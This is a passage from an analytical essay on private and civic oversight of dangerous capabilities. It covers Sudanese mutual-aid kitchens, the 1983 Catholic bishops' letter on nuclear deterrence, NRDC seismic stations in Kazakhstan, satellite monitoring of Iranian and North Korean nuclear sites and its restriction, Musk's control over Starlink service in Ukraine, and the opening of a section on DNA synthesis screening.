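Raising the share that reaches the groups from 70% to 80% of the $25 million allocated in 2025 would give them another $2.5 million, about a seventh more. The American freeze took away perhaps three-quarters of their flexible cash. Cutting out intermediaries is worthwhile where it is safe, but the total amount of money matters much more.

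Mercy Corps' *Sudan Informal Social Protection Monitoring* (2026) describes groups that expanded on a single grant and closed when it ran out, including a kitchen in Um Rawaba. The aid charity recommends steady, flexible funding over longer periods.

Noe cites a 2024 review that found the rooms far more efficient than international charities, but part of that efficiency comes from volunteers working unpaid and without the protection that professional aid workers receive. The rooms also couldn't replace the large agencies, because a neighbourhood group can't run a vaccination campaign across a city. During a cholera epidemic, UN funds paid $27.5 million for vaccination, treatment centres and hygiene, and daily cases in Khartoum fell from 1,500 to fewer than 30, though some of that fall might have happened anyway, since epidemics also subside on their own.

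### How far neighbours can replace outside help

The response in Sudan largely supports Quarantelli's finding that people in a disaster help one another instead of panicking. The University of Sussex reports that volunteers mobilised within 48 to 72 hours of the first fighting, while public services were collapsing.

The volunteers already had contact lists, experience of making decisions together and practice from responding to Covid-19, so their response was less spontaneous than it looks. Firestone had a similar advantage against Ebola in Liberia. Without resistance committees, people would probably still have fed their neighbours, but not built a network across 18 states.

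Social ties are also a less dependable safety net than the rooms' success suggests. In March 2026 Mercy Corps surveyed 1,952 households in four localities in Central Darfur and River Nile states, and found that 54% had nobody outside their immediate family to turn to. The best-fed households tended to get help from friends and relatives, and the hungriest from kitchens and other community groups. Among households headed by women, 27% used such groups, compared with 12% of those headed by men. The kitchens therefore seem to partly make up for a lack of connections, though not for everyone. In Berber, a rural locality, 52% of households whose head was under 25 had received no help from anybody in the previous six months.

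Long crises weaken these ties. In Wasat Jabal Marrah, where nearly 224,000 displaced people live alongside a host population of similar size, 61% of the hosts said their ability to help had shrunk. Across all four localities, however, about two-thirds of households reported no recent change in the support they could give or receive. All four were relatively stable, so this result may not apply to besieged towns.

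Quarantelli's evidence came from events that do most of their damage within days or weeks and leave other regions able to send help. The Sudanese volunteers have carried on for more than three and a half years, which is good evidence that willingness to help can outlast a short emergency, but not that neighbours can keep one another alive without outside supplies. Ten of the 11 mutual aid groups Mercy Corps interviewed called money a major obstacle. Members of the other group, a small village initiative in the Nuba Mountains, still collected donations from relatives overseas.

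The American aid freeze is the closest Sudan has come to a test of what happens when outside help stops. The volunteers stayed, but most of their kitchens closed within weeks, and some reopened only because Sudanese abroad sent money. In a global catastrophe, those donors might be hungry too. People would probably still share what they had, but the kitchens would need another source of food. Some rooms have begun to plant community gardens.

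## Citizens and churches as watchdogs over nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are hard for outsiders to keep watch over because governments test them underground, make the material for them in guarded plants and keep the plans for using them secret. Since the 1980s, people have tried to do so with moral argument, seismometers, leaked secrets and satellite photographs. All of these methods except moral argument require someone else's permission or help.

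### The Catholic bishops' letter

In May 1983 the Roman Catholic bishops of the United States voted 238 to 9 to approve a letter on nuclear weapons, *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*. In the letter, the bishops asked whether a Christian could support their own government's strategy. It contained no secret information.

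The bishops began with the just-war tradition, which lets a nation defend itself but forbids it to attack civilians or do more harm than the cause can justify. They argued that no cause could justify a nuclear war because it would kill indiscriminately, and they doubted that anyone could keep such a war limited. But they did not ask the United States to give up its weapons at once, because they thought deterrence, which means threatening to retaliate so that nobody attacks first, could be morally acceptable on three conditions. *The Harvest of Justice is Sown in Peace* restated these ten years later: the weapons could serve only to deter nuclear use by others, the goal had to be a sufficient arsenal and not a superior one, and deterrence had to be a step towards disarmament.

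These conditions gave readers a standard for judging a new missile or war plan, which is why the letter counts as watchdog work. But the position has a weakness. If using the weapons would be wrong, a threat to use them is either a bluff or a plan to do wrong, and a bluff doesn't deter anyone if everyone knows about it.

Five bishops spent about three years drafting the letter, according to Pattison (2022). They heard from theologians and two former defence secretaries, and met the serving secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The Reagan administration objected anyway. William Clark, the president's national security adviser, complained that an early draft misread American policy and ignored American proposals to reduce arms. Michael Novak, a Catholic writer, published a rival letter defending deterrence. The Jesuit magazine America granted that much of the letter went against the conventional wisdom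 of strategic planners, but replied that this wisdom had done little to curb the arms race.

Other Catholics came to think the bishops had been too lenient. By 1993 the Soviet threat had gone, and some wanted to withdraw even the bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence because the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to eliminate their weapons. Others thought this acceptance was still justified because arsenals had shrunk and some of the remaining weapons deterred real threats.

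The letter's effect on policy is hard to find. A later assessment in America concluded that the nuclear states had made deterrence permanent instead of moving towards disarmament, and that the United States was spending more than $30 billion a year on its weapons. By that account governments had failed the bishops' third condition. Arsenals did shrink a great deal after 1983, but the end of the Cold War is a sufficient explanation. The clearest effect was on the argument itself, because senior officials had to defend nuclear strategy in moral terms to people they could not dismiss as radicals. (Religious scholars took up a similar role in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on military AI.)

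### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The bishops had also called for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In July 1986, the newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* explained that the Reagan administration refused to stop testing, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban. Scientists could check that claim by studying how well instruments detected explosions through rock.

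A seismometer records ground movement as waves pass. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and sends out strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively more of the waves that shake the ground from side to side. Comparing the two kinds of wave usually shows whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, and the arrival times at several stations show where it happened. Very small explosions are harder to detect because their faint, rapid vibrations die out with distance. A government could also try to muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. Both problems are reasons to put instruments close to the test site.

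Seismologists can estimate an explosion's size too, but less precisely. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield:

- magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The value of b is roughly 0.75, and a depends on the local rock. The value of a mattered because a 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of a wave's energy than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a distant station records a stronger signal from the same bomb if it explodes in Kazakhstan. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference is 0.3 units of magnitude. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would get 150 × 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 377 kilotons, and wrongly conclude that the test had far exceeded the limit.

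On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. In its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), NRDC said it wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to collect data that would improve estimates of yield.

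Researchers from three American universities opened the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July (Berger, Brune and colleagues, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*). The Soviet leadership formally endorsed the agreement the same day. Its decision, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), accepted a memo signed by the foreign minister, the defence minister and the head of the nuclear weapons industry, among others, so the project was private only on the American side. One participating seismologist told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons, but he thought the experiments were worth doing anyway. Moscow had an obvious political reason, since it had suspended its own tests and wanted Washington to do the same.

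Both governments limited what the scientists could do. A spokesman for the Soviet Academy told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that no foreigners had ever had permission to come within 100 kilometres of the test site. But when the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing early in 1987, it told the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to the same newspaper's *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. This prevented the team from recording a nuclear test, although it had come to show that nearby instruments could monitor a test ban.

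The United States was less welcoming than the Soviet Union, which had let Americans into Kazakhstan even though they did not represent their government. In October 1986, U.S. officials said that visiting Soviet seismologists could not see the planned station sites in California and Nevada because they did not represent the Soviet government, the Los Angeles Times reported.

The scientists partly got around the ban on recording tests. In September 1987, fourteen Americans and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in the region of the test site. Because they knew the size and timing of each blast, they could measure how the local rock carried seismic waves, which a formula based on Nevada did not account for.

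In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) argue that the deadlock in negotiations broke because the allegations of Soviet violations were found to be mistaken. They conclude that scientists and private organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. The timing gives them some support. A Los Angeles Times editorial, *It's Encouraging*, noted that Moscow approved the expedition shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. In 1988 the governments measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the 150-kiloton treaty came into force two years later.

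That conclusion gives the scientists too much credit, because a Soviet leader who wanted a test ban had let them in, and the easing of the Cold War explains much of what followed. Their technical contribution is clearer, since stations inside the Soviet Union helped the United States estimate Soviet yields more accurately. After 1986 it was also hard to argue that Moscow would never admit foreign monitors. But for years the project failed to bring about a test ban, which was the main question. The United States kept testing until 1992, because verification had been only part of its reason for refusing a ban.

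### The exiles who exposed Natanz

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two secret nuclear facilities that Iran was building at Natanz and Arak. Iran was using front companies to buy equipment for them. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012) recount the episode in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*.

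The Council was the political wing of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, a movement that wanted to overthrow Iran's government and that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. It stood to gain from anything that isolated Tehran. Its own account, *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), called both places nuclear weapons sites, which the construction work could not prove. Such a motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. In the same period, Iraqi exiles with a similar motive were passing on stories about their own country's weapons that turned out to be false.

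The Institute for Science and International Security, a small private research group in Washington, checked the exiles' claims. It used their information to locate the two sites and then obtained satellite images of them, as it explained in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*. CNN broadcast pictures of Natanz on 12 December. The next day the State Department said that Iran clearly meant to harden and bury the plant, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003).

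The exiles probably told governments little new. In December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs reported that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year. About six months before his article, the United States had given some of what it knew, including the location, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a nuclear policy blog, used his report to show that the inspectors had heard about Natanz before the press conference.

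The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* says it is widely believed that Israel gave the exiles the evidence. That is plausible, since a state can use exiles to publish a secret without revealing how it learned it, but a widespread belief is weak evidence. If it is true, the apparently independent warning came from a government. The satellite images were a better check because they did not depend on the exiles' honesty, although the exiles had told the analysts where to look.

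Sources also disagree about how well the exiles understood what they had exposed. The Monitor says they announced an enrichment plant, where centrifuges concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Arms Control Wonk describes them as less accurate and objects to the phrase "nuclear fuel production".

The exiles changed the politics, because the inspectors could now question Iran openly about something that had been shown on television. Iran put off a visit by the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, more than once, but he reached Natanz in February 2003. Enrichment was legal for Iran, and it had refused to accept a newer rule requiring it to declare a plant before starting to build it. But the secrecy prompted an investigation that uncovered other undeclared work, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations.

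### What private analysts can see from orbit

Analysts outside government now do this sort of work routinely. They have followed one building at Yongbyon in North Korea, where the IAEA has had no inspectors since 2009, from the first weeks of its construction. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that construction began in mid-December 2024 and that the exterior was complete by early June 2025. Its pictures supported the IAEA's statement that the building resembled a known enrichment plant. By April 2026 the building had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units, according to CSIS. Analysts still identify its purpose mostly from its shape and equipment.

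Iran's Pickaxe Mountain is much harder to monitor, because the important part is under granite. The Institute for Science and International Security has watched the tunnels, near Natanz, since work began in late 2020. In its *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, the institute judged that the site was not yet operating when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and suggested that this could be why they did not bomb it.

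CSIS offered at least three possible explanations for the work there in October 2025, including the centrifuge assembly hall that Iran had originally announced. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had said that satellite pictures could not settle the question and that IAEA inspectors should. He was right about the pictures, but CSIS noted that Iran was keeping the inspectors out.

Later satellite images have shown more activity but not its purpose. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain than in any earlier year. Workers had reinforced the tunnel entrances, paved roads and cleared excavated rock. Norman, Peled and Ward (2026) reported in *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges inside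 after the 2025 war. The CSIS analysts could neither confirm nor refute this, according to NDTV (2026).

The risk of error is greatest when a new site appears near a nuclear one. In late November 2026 the Institute reported a deeply buried complex at Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear site at Isfahan, but said its purpose was unclear. The location suggests a link to the nuclear programme. Sam Lair, an analyst at another think tank, thought the tunnel entrances looked like those of Iran's missile bases and that it was too early to be sure, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). Such caution matters because President Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, and a confident mistake by a private analyst could help make the case for a strike.

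### When companies withhold the pictures

Private analysts seldom own satellites, so they buy pictures from companies such as Planet Labs and Vantor (formerly Maxar), both American. In 2026 both companies restricted the supply. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Planet delayed its new pictures of the region by four days, then by two weeks, and said that this was its own decision, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April it began withholding them indefinitely, including everything taken since 9 March, and told customers that the US government had asked all suppliers to do so. Vantor said that the government had not contacted it and that its restrictions followed its own policy, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

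A request from the US government has much the same effect as an order here. US law allows the government to restrict the companies it licenses, and ETV Bharat (2026) reported that suppliers limit access themselves to avoid penalties. The government is also their largest customer, as the open-source researcher Ollie Ballinger pointed out in an article summarised by Militarnyi (2026).

The government was responding to a real danger. Leaked Iranian documents show that Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and used it to watch American bases, including one in Saudi Arabia, according to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. But an American company's restrictions do not affect a satellite Iran already owns. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American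 firms had stopped covering.

The restrictions also protected the government from embarrassment. Early in the war, journalists had used satellite pictures to show that a precision weapon hit a girls' school in Minab, where about 175 people died. A US military investigation later concluded that the United States was responsible. Other pictures showed more damage to American bases than the administration had admitted. In GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat said that even a two-week delay made it harder to establish facts while events were still unfolding.

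Nuclear analysts can usually tolerate a two-week delay because a tunnel under a mountain doesn't move, but a gap of several months is more serious. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* reported that Planet restored about 250,000 pictures of nearly 800 Iranian military sites in early July. CNN and the Institute then examined new pictures from June and July and found repairs at Pickaxe Mountain and at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. According to RBC-Ukraine, temporary covers had gone up over holes left by the bombing, and concrete mixers arrived a few weeks later. Some of this work took place while a memorandum of understanding between Iran and the United States was in force, so the pictures were relevant to whether Iran was complying with it.

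A short delay to protect troops is easy to defend, but months of restrictions on Gaza and southern Lebanon are much harder to justify. LB.ua (2026) reported that the restrictions were still in place in July. By late November, Planet had only partly restored access to the region.

Analysts have some ways around a blackout. For its September study of Pickaxe Mountain, CSIS used pictures from Airbus and Satellogic as well as data from the European Union's public satellites, according to Financial News (2026). Some newsrooms have used the public data, which are free, to estimate damage to buildings, Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) reported. The data can show a new road but not identify a truck, because each pixel in even the sharpest optical images covers ten metres of ground. Their release can also be delayed at the United States' request. In July the EU agreed to such a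 request and delayed its images of the Gulf by 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf*.

Planet's customers were in much the same position as the seismologists in Kazakhstan, who lost their readings just when there was a nuclear test to record. Outside investigators of AI companies also depend on what a company will let them see. Buying satellite images from suppliers in several countries makes it harder for any one government to cut off analysts' access, but small research groups and human rights organisations may not be able to afford it. The American government may also gain more control over the satellite companies that work with it, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate them.

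## Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of SpaceX, the American rocket company that Elon Musk heads. Ukraine's army and many of its civil services have relied on it since the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. When Ukraine's military connection slowed in October 2026, drones stopped in mid-flight and fell, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*.

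### What SpaceX can turn off

A Starlink terminal is a flat antenna about the size of a folded newspaper, as Reuters' *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* describes it. It exchanges radio signals with one of more than 11,000 satellites, which pass the data to a ground station, sometimes by laser through other satellites. These satellites fly only a few hundred kilometres up, whereas traditional communications satellites orbit at about 36,000 km. Radio travels at 300,000 km per second, so the time a signal takes to go up and come down again is very different:

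- at 36,000 km: 72,000 ÷ 300,000 = 0.24 seconds
- at 550 km: 1,100 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.004 seconds

When a pilot steers a drone by live video through a satellite, the picture has to travel to the pilot and the command has to travel back. Over an older satellite, the two trips add a delay of about half a second, during which a drone flying at 160 km/h covers more than 20 metres.

The buyer owns the terminal, but SpaceX runs the network and can refuse to serve an area, suspend an account, or admit only terminals on an approved list. It can also set a speed limit, because aiming a signal at a terminal requires tracking its location, which also reveals its speed.

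These controls differ in how precisely they can target users. Refusing to serve an area can't cut off one army without the other when they are a few kilometres apart. A speed limit cuts off drones but not trenches or hospitals, and it affects Russian and Ukrainian drones alike. A list of approved terminals can distinguish between the two sides if it is accurate.

### How Ukraine came to depend on it

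Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for help two days into the invasion, and Musk switched the service on within hours. The first terminals arrived on 28 February 2022, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). Russia was attacking Ukraine's ground-based communications, and no government had a comparable network to offer.

About 47,000 Starlink terminals were working in Ukraine by December 2023 and around 200,000 by autumn 2025, only half of which had come through official channels. Military units use them to talk to headquarters, share intelligence and watch live video from drones. One artilleryman said that with a live feed his unit could start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes. Hospitals and schools also use Starlink. Ukraine's dependence grew gradually as terminals were added, and nobody had to decide whether a country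 at war should rely on a single foreign company.

### Money, Crimea and Kherson

Ukraine's allies have paid for Starlink subscriptions and tens of thousands of terminals since 2022, according to *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026). SpaceX also covered part of the cost, but in September 2022 it wrote to the Pentagon that it could not fund the service indefinitely. It asked the government to take over the cost, which it put at nearly $400 million for the following year. CNN reported the letter in October, and Musk soon said SpaceX would keep paying anyway. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX.

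Elon Musk said that in 2022 he refused an emergency request to activate Starlink near Crimea because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions barred him from serving Crimea without government approval. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) had originally said that Musk ordered engineers to turn off coverage there as Ukrainian sea drones were approaching the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and Isaacson accepted the correction.

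In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious episode from September 2022. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) cites three people familiar with the order, who said that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. More than 100 terminals reportedly went dark. Drone pilots lost their video, artillery units lost their targeting, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. A later Associated Press account, summarised by LB.ua, presents the order as fact and says that Musk feared Russian escalation. The public evidence is still limited to three unnamed sources and a brief company denial. Russian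 troops still left the city of Kherson in November 2022, so the order, if Musk gave it, probably delayed Ukraine's advance more than it prevented it.

Musk declined to extend Starlink service to Crimea, but in Kherson he allegedly withdrew existing service from soldiers who had planned an attack around it.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the use of Starlink to control drones. The military alternative was Starshield, a more heavily encrypted service that SpaceX provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. A contract that became public in December 2024 moved 2,500 of Ukraine's terminals onto Starshield, in addition to an earlier 500. Ukraine had roughly 160,000 terminals at the time, so these agreements covered fewer than 2%.

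Starlink was also interrupted by accident. On 24 July 2025 it failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it was down along the whole front. SpaceX blamed its own software, so a guarantee that Musk would never switch the service off would not have prevented the outage.

### Blocking the Russian terminals

By then Russian forces were using Starlink too. American sanctions forbid its sale to Russia, and SpaceX said in 2024 that it did no business with the Russian government or military. But Russian buyers imported terminals through third countries and activated accounts in other people's names, according to The Insider's *No connection*. From late 2025 Russian units fitted terminals to many attack drones, which made the drones hard to jam and let pilots chase moving vehicles far behind the front. On 27 January 2026 one of these drones reportedly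 hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

SpaceX and the Ukrainian government acted within days. By 31 January the network was cutting off terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h. On 2 February Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through a battlefield data system, and civilians through public service centres or a government website. On 5 February the ministry said the Russian terminals were blocked. Ukrainian drones could keep flying because their terminals had access to Starshield's protocols, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

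The list also cut off some Ukrainians. Tetiana Chornovol, a Ukrainian officer, said two of her combat positions lost communication (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). This was predictable because half the terminals in the country had arrived unofficially.

Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. The timing suggests that the block helped, though other things may have too. Russia's defence ministry said that losing Starlink had made no difference to its drone forces. This claim infuriated pro-Russian military bloggers, one of whom had already admitted that there was no alternative to Starlink "at all, right now". The bloggers are more credible than the ministry here, since they had no reason to exaggerate a Russian setback.

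This was the most useful exercise of private control, but it came after evidence of Russian use first emerged in 2024. It also left Ukraine's fast drones dependent on an exemption that someone outside Ukraine could revoke.

### The slowdown of October 2026

In March 2025 Musk wrote that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine or use them as a bargaining chip. On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones with Starshield terminals began losing their connection above about 160 km/h. Meduza reports that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and then rose again.

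The open-source project Oko Gora recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the daily average for the previous month, according to Kuragina. One day is a small sample, and a drone that loses its link can't send back the video that would prove a hit. But commanders also described failed missions, and one said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. President Volodymyr Zelensky said civilians died because interceptor drones could no longer stop as many Russian attacks.

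Musk wrote on 15 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limit came from the military or ultimately the president. Three officials told Reuters that the order to limit Ukraine's Starshield service came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. They said Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed. A senior US official answered that "the president" had made no such request, which left open whether one of his staff had.

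Five days later The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown himself. Some officials said he had acted alone, while another person said he had first spoken to President Trump and others, according to *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, the Journal article as carried by Hindustan Times. After the news broke, SpaceX staff called the White House, seeking a shared message that the two had coordinated. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the decision belonged to SpaceX. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, denied that Washington had reduced Ukraine's access and pointed to the terms of service, as Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military* reported.

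Musk later admitted that SpaceX had slowed Starlink, the commercial service. He said this was because Ukraine had broken its terms by using it for drone attacks. Ukrainian officials denied this. Musk still said that only the government could limit Starshield.

The reports may be more consistent with each other than the denials are, since someone in the White House could have asked for the slowdown and Musk could have given the technical order. The name "Starshield" adds to the confusion. Hindustan Times' *Starshield, the SpaceX satellite service Ukraine’s drones rely on* explains that it covers both a service that runs over SpaceX's own satellites and a separate set of satellites that the government owns. It is unclear whether the government's satellites serve Ukraine. Musk's statement could therefore be accurate about those satellites but misleading about the service Ukraine had lost.

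The most likely motive is also disputed. Trump had blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high fuel prices and had been pressing Ukraine to stop them. But Starshield doesn't operate over Russia, and the drones that hit refineries don't use it, so slowing it could punish Ukraine for the attacks but not stop them.

Four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out who was responsible. He declined, calling it a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). This is a poor answer, because the senators wanted to know whether American officials had approved the change or known about it in advance, and the two services that manage the contract are badly placed to investigate the White House or their own department.

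Zelensky announced on 24 October that speeds were back to normal, but from about 10 November Ukrainian units again met a limit of 161 km/h (100 mph) along the front line and over Russian-occupied territory. *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (Hourani, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the Ukrainian defence ministry that it was imposing no restrictions and that the problem was technical. Zelensky did not believe it. A technical fault would be unlikely to follow the front line and take effect at a round number of miles per hour.

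The cap mattered most for air defence, because Russia had begun nightly attacks with jet-powered drones, which Ukraine prefers to shoot down over occupied land before they reach its cities. Zelensky also objected that limiting only the occupied areas treats them as if they no longer belonged to Ukraine. According to h.ua's *Зеленський про роботу Starshield і обмеження* (2026), the limit was still in place there at the end of November, and Zelensky said he did not know who had made the political decision. Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026) reports that Musk repeated in early December that he had restricted only Starlink, and that NATO could not tell who was responsible either.

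### A fast supplier without a public mandate

SpaceX did much that no government managed. It connected a country under invasion within days, and it blocked the Russian terminals almost as fast. A supplier that waited for a treaty or a tender in 2022 would have been little use.

Musk's fear of escalation was also reasonable. President Biden said in October 2022 that the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Russia had threatened Western satellites that supported Ukraine, so SpaceX's satellites were at risk. Russia did not use nuclear weapons or destroy satellites when Ukraine recovered Kherson and struck the fleet at Sevastopol that autumn, but the danger may still have been real.

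The objection is to how Musk acted on his fear of escalation. An elected government that restrains an ally can consult its intelligence agencies, must deal with that ally afterwards, and can lose the next election. Musk had no duty to explain himself, and soldiers near Kherson could not have appealed. A supplier that fears escalation can publish its limits before a battle, so that nobody's life depends on a connection that may be cut. By that standard, the refusal over Crimea is defensible but the reported order over Kherson is not, even if the same fear motivated both.

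The events of October 2026 complicate this argument, because putting an elected government in charge may have caused the trouble. Whether the US president or a businessman decides such things matters a great deal to Americans but little to a Ukrainian drone pilot, because neither answers to Ukraine.

### Contracts, public ownership and legal duties

A binding contract is the cheapest remedy. According to Yeni Şafak's *US senators demand Pentagon probe into Starshield disruptions in Ukraine*, the senators wrote that Ukraine's arrangement before October gave it unlimited speeds. But the Pentagon is Starshield's main customer, and a contract can't protect Ukraine if the Pentagon wants the service slowed. So Ukraine, or a European ally that pays the bills, would need to be a party to it. The contract would have to name the areas and speeds it covers and require notice before any change, much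 as a military AI contract might set out a supplier's limits in advance.

Even the Pentagon has found SpaceX hard to bargain with. Reuters reported that, during the war with Iran, the company argued that some military users paying about $5,000 per terminal should have been buying Starshield at five times the price.

Public ownership would give a government more control, though perhaps less than it expects. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reports that the hundreds of Starshield satellites can pass data by laser through the thousands of commercial ones. The American state therefore still relies on SpaceX's network. For an ally, American ownership only confirms that Washington controls access. Ukraine has already asked for US approval, and for more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine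 Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

A legal duty of supply would treat a dominant satellite network like an electricity company, which can't disconnect a paying customer just because its owner dislikes what the customer is doing. The difficulty is deciding which government would impose it. Congress could bind SpaceX, but it would also have to bind the president, who has his own reasons to want the power to cut off service. The European Union called on SpaceX in November to restore the service but couldn't compel it to. Ukraine could threaten to withdraw SpaceX's licence to operate there, but withdrawing it would cut off Ukraine's own army.

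### Rival networks

In 2026 no competitor is close to Starlink's size. Europe's main working alternative is OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat and has more than 600 satellites. In April 2025 Eutelsat's chief executive said that fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine were using its satellites. When the EU ordered its own secure network, IRIS², in December 2024, it planned for about 290 satellites and full service around 2030.

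The October slowdown made such projects more urgent. Iceye, a Finnish satellite company, agreed with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry to explore an independent Ukrainian system. Canada has put CA$2.3 billion into a contract for the Telesat Lightspeed network, according to *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). Other NATO members also want their own networks, according to *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026). Russia also wants its own network, and Ukrainian intelligence says that Russian forces already use a new one, Rassvet, over Ukraine, according to *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026).

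Some Ukrainian units have turned to HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service that also works over Russia, according to NTV's *Ukrayna, Starshield'daki hız kısıtlamaları nedeniyle İsrail merkezli uydu sistemine yöneldi* (2026). It takes more skill to use than Starlink, and crews need a specialist on hand. Other units relay radio signals from drone to drone or use mobile phone networks, which cover only some areas and are easier to jam. HiSKY is another foreign company that could also withdraw its service, but units with two suppliers are less likely to lose all satellite service at once.

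Kuragina thinks the most realistic course is to combine several kinds of connection with drones that can steer themselves. SpaceX, the White House and Russian jammers can't disrupt a drone that needs no link, but its own pilot also can't call it off after seeing a school bus on the road.

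## DNA manufacturers that screen their customers

DNA manufacturers make genetic material to order, and many refuse to sell certain sequences to customers they can't verify. Like SpaceX, they control access to something most customers could not easily make themselves. But SpaceX has no close rival, while a customer refused by one DNA manufacturer can try another, so screening protects the public only if nearly every company does it. The industry began screening without being legally required to.

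### What the companies sell

A customer sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and mails it to them. Biologists use such DNA to develop drugs and crops, among other uses, and the great majority of orders are harmless. Even a piece of a pathogen's DNA generally does no damage by itself, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), but a skilled person might use it to rebuild a virus or make an existing microbe more dangerous.

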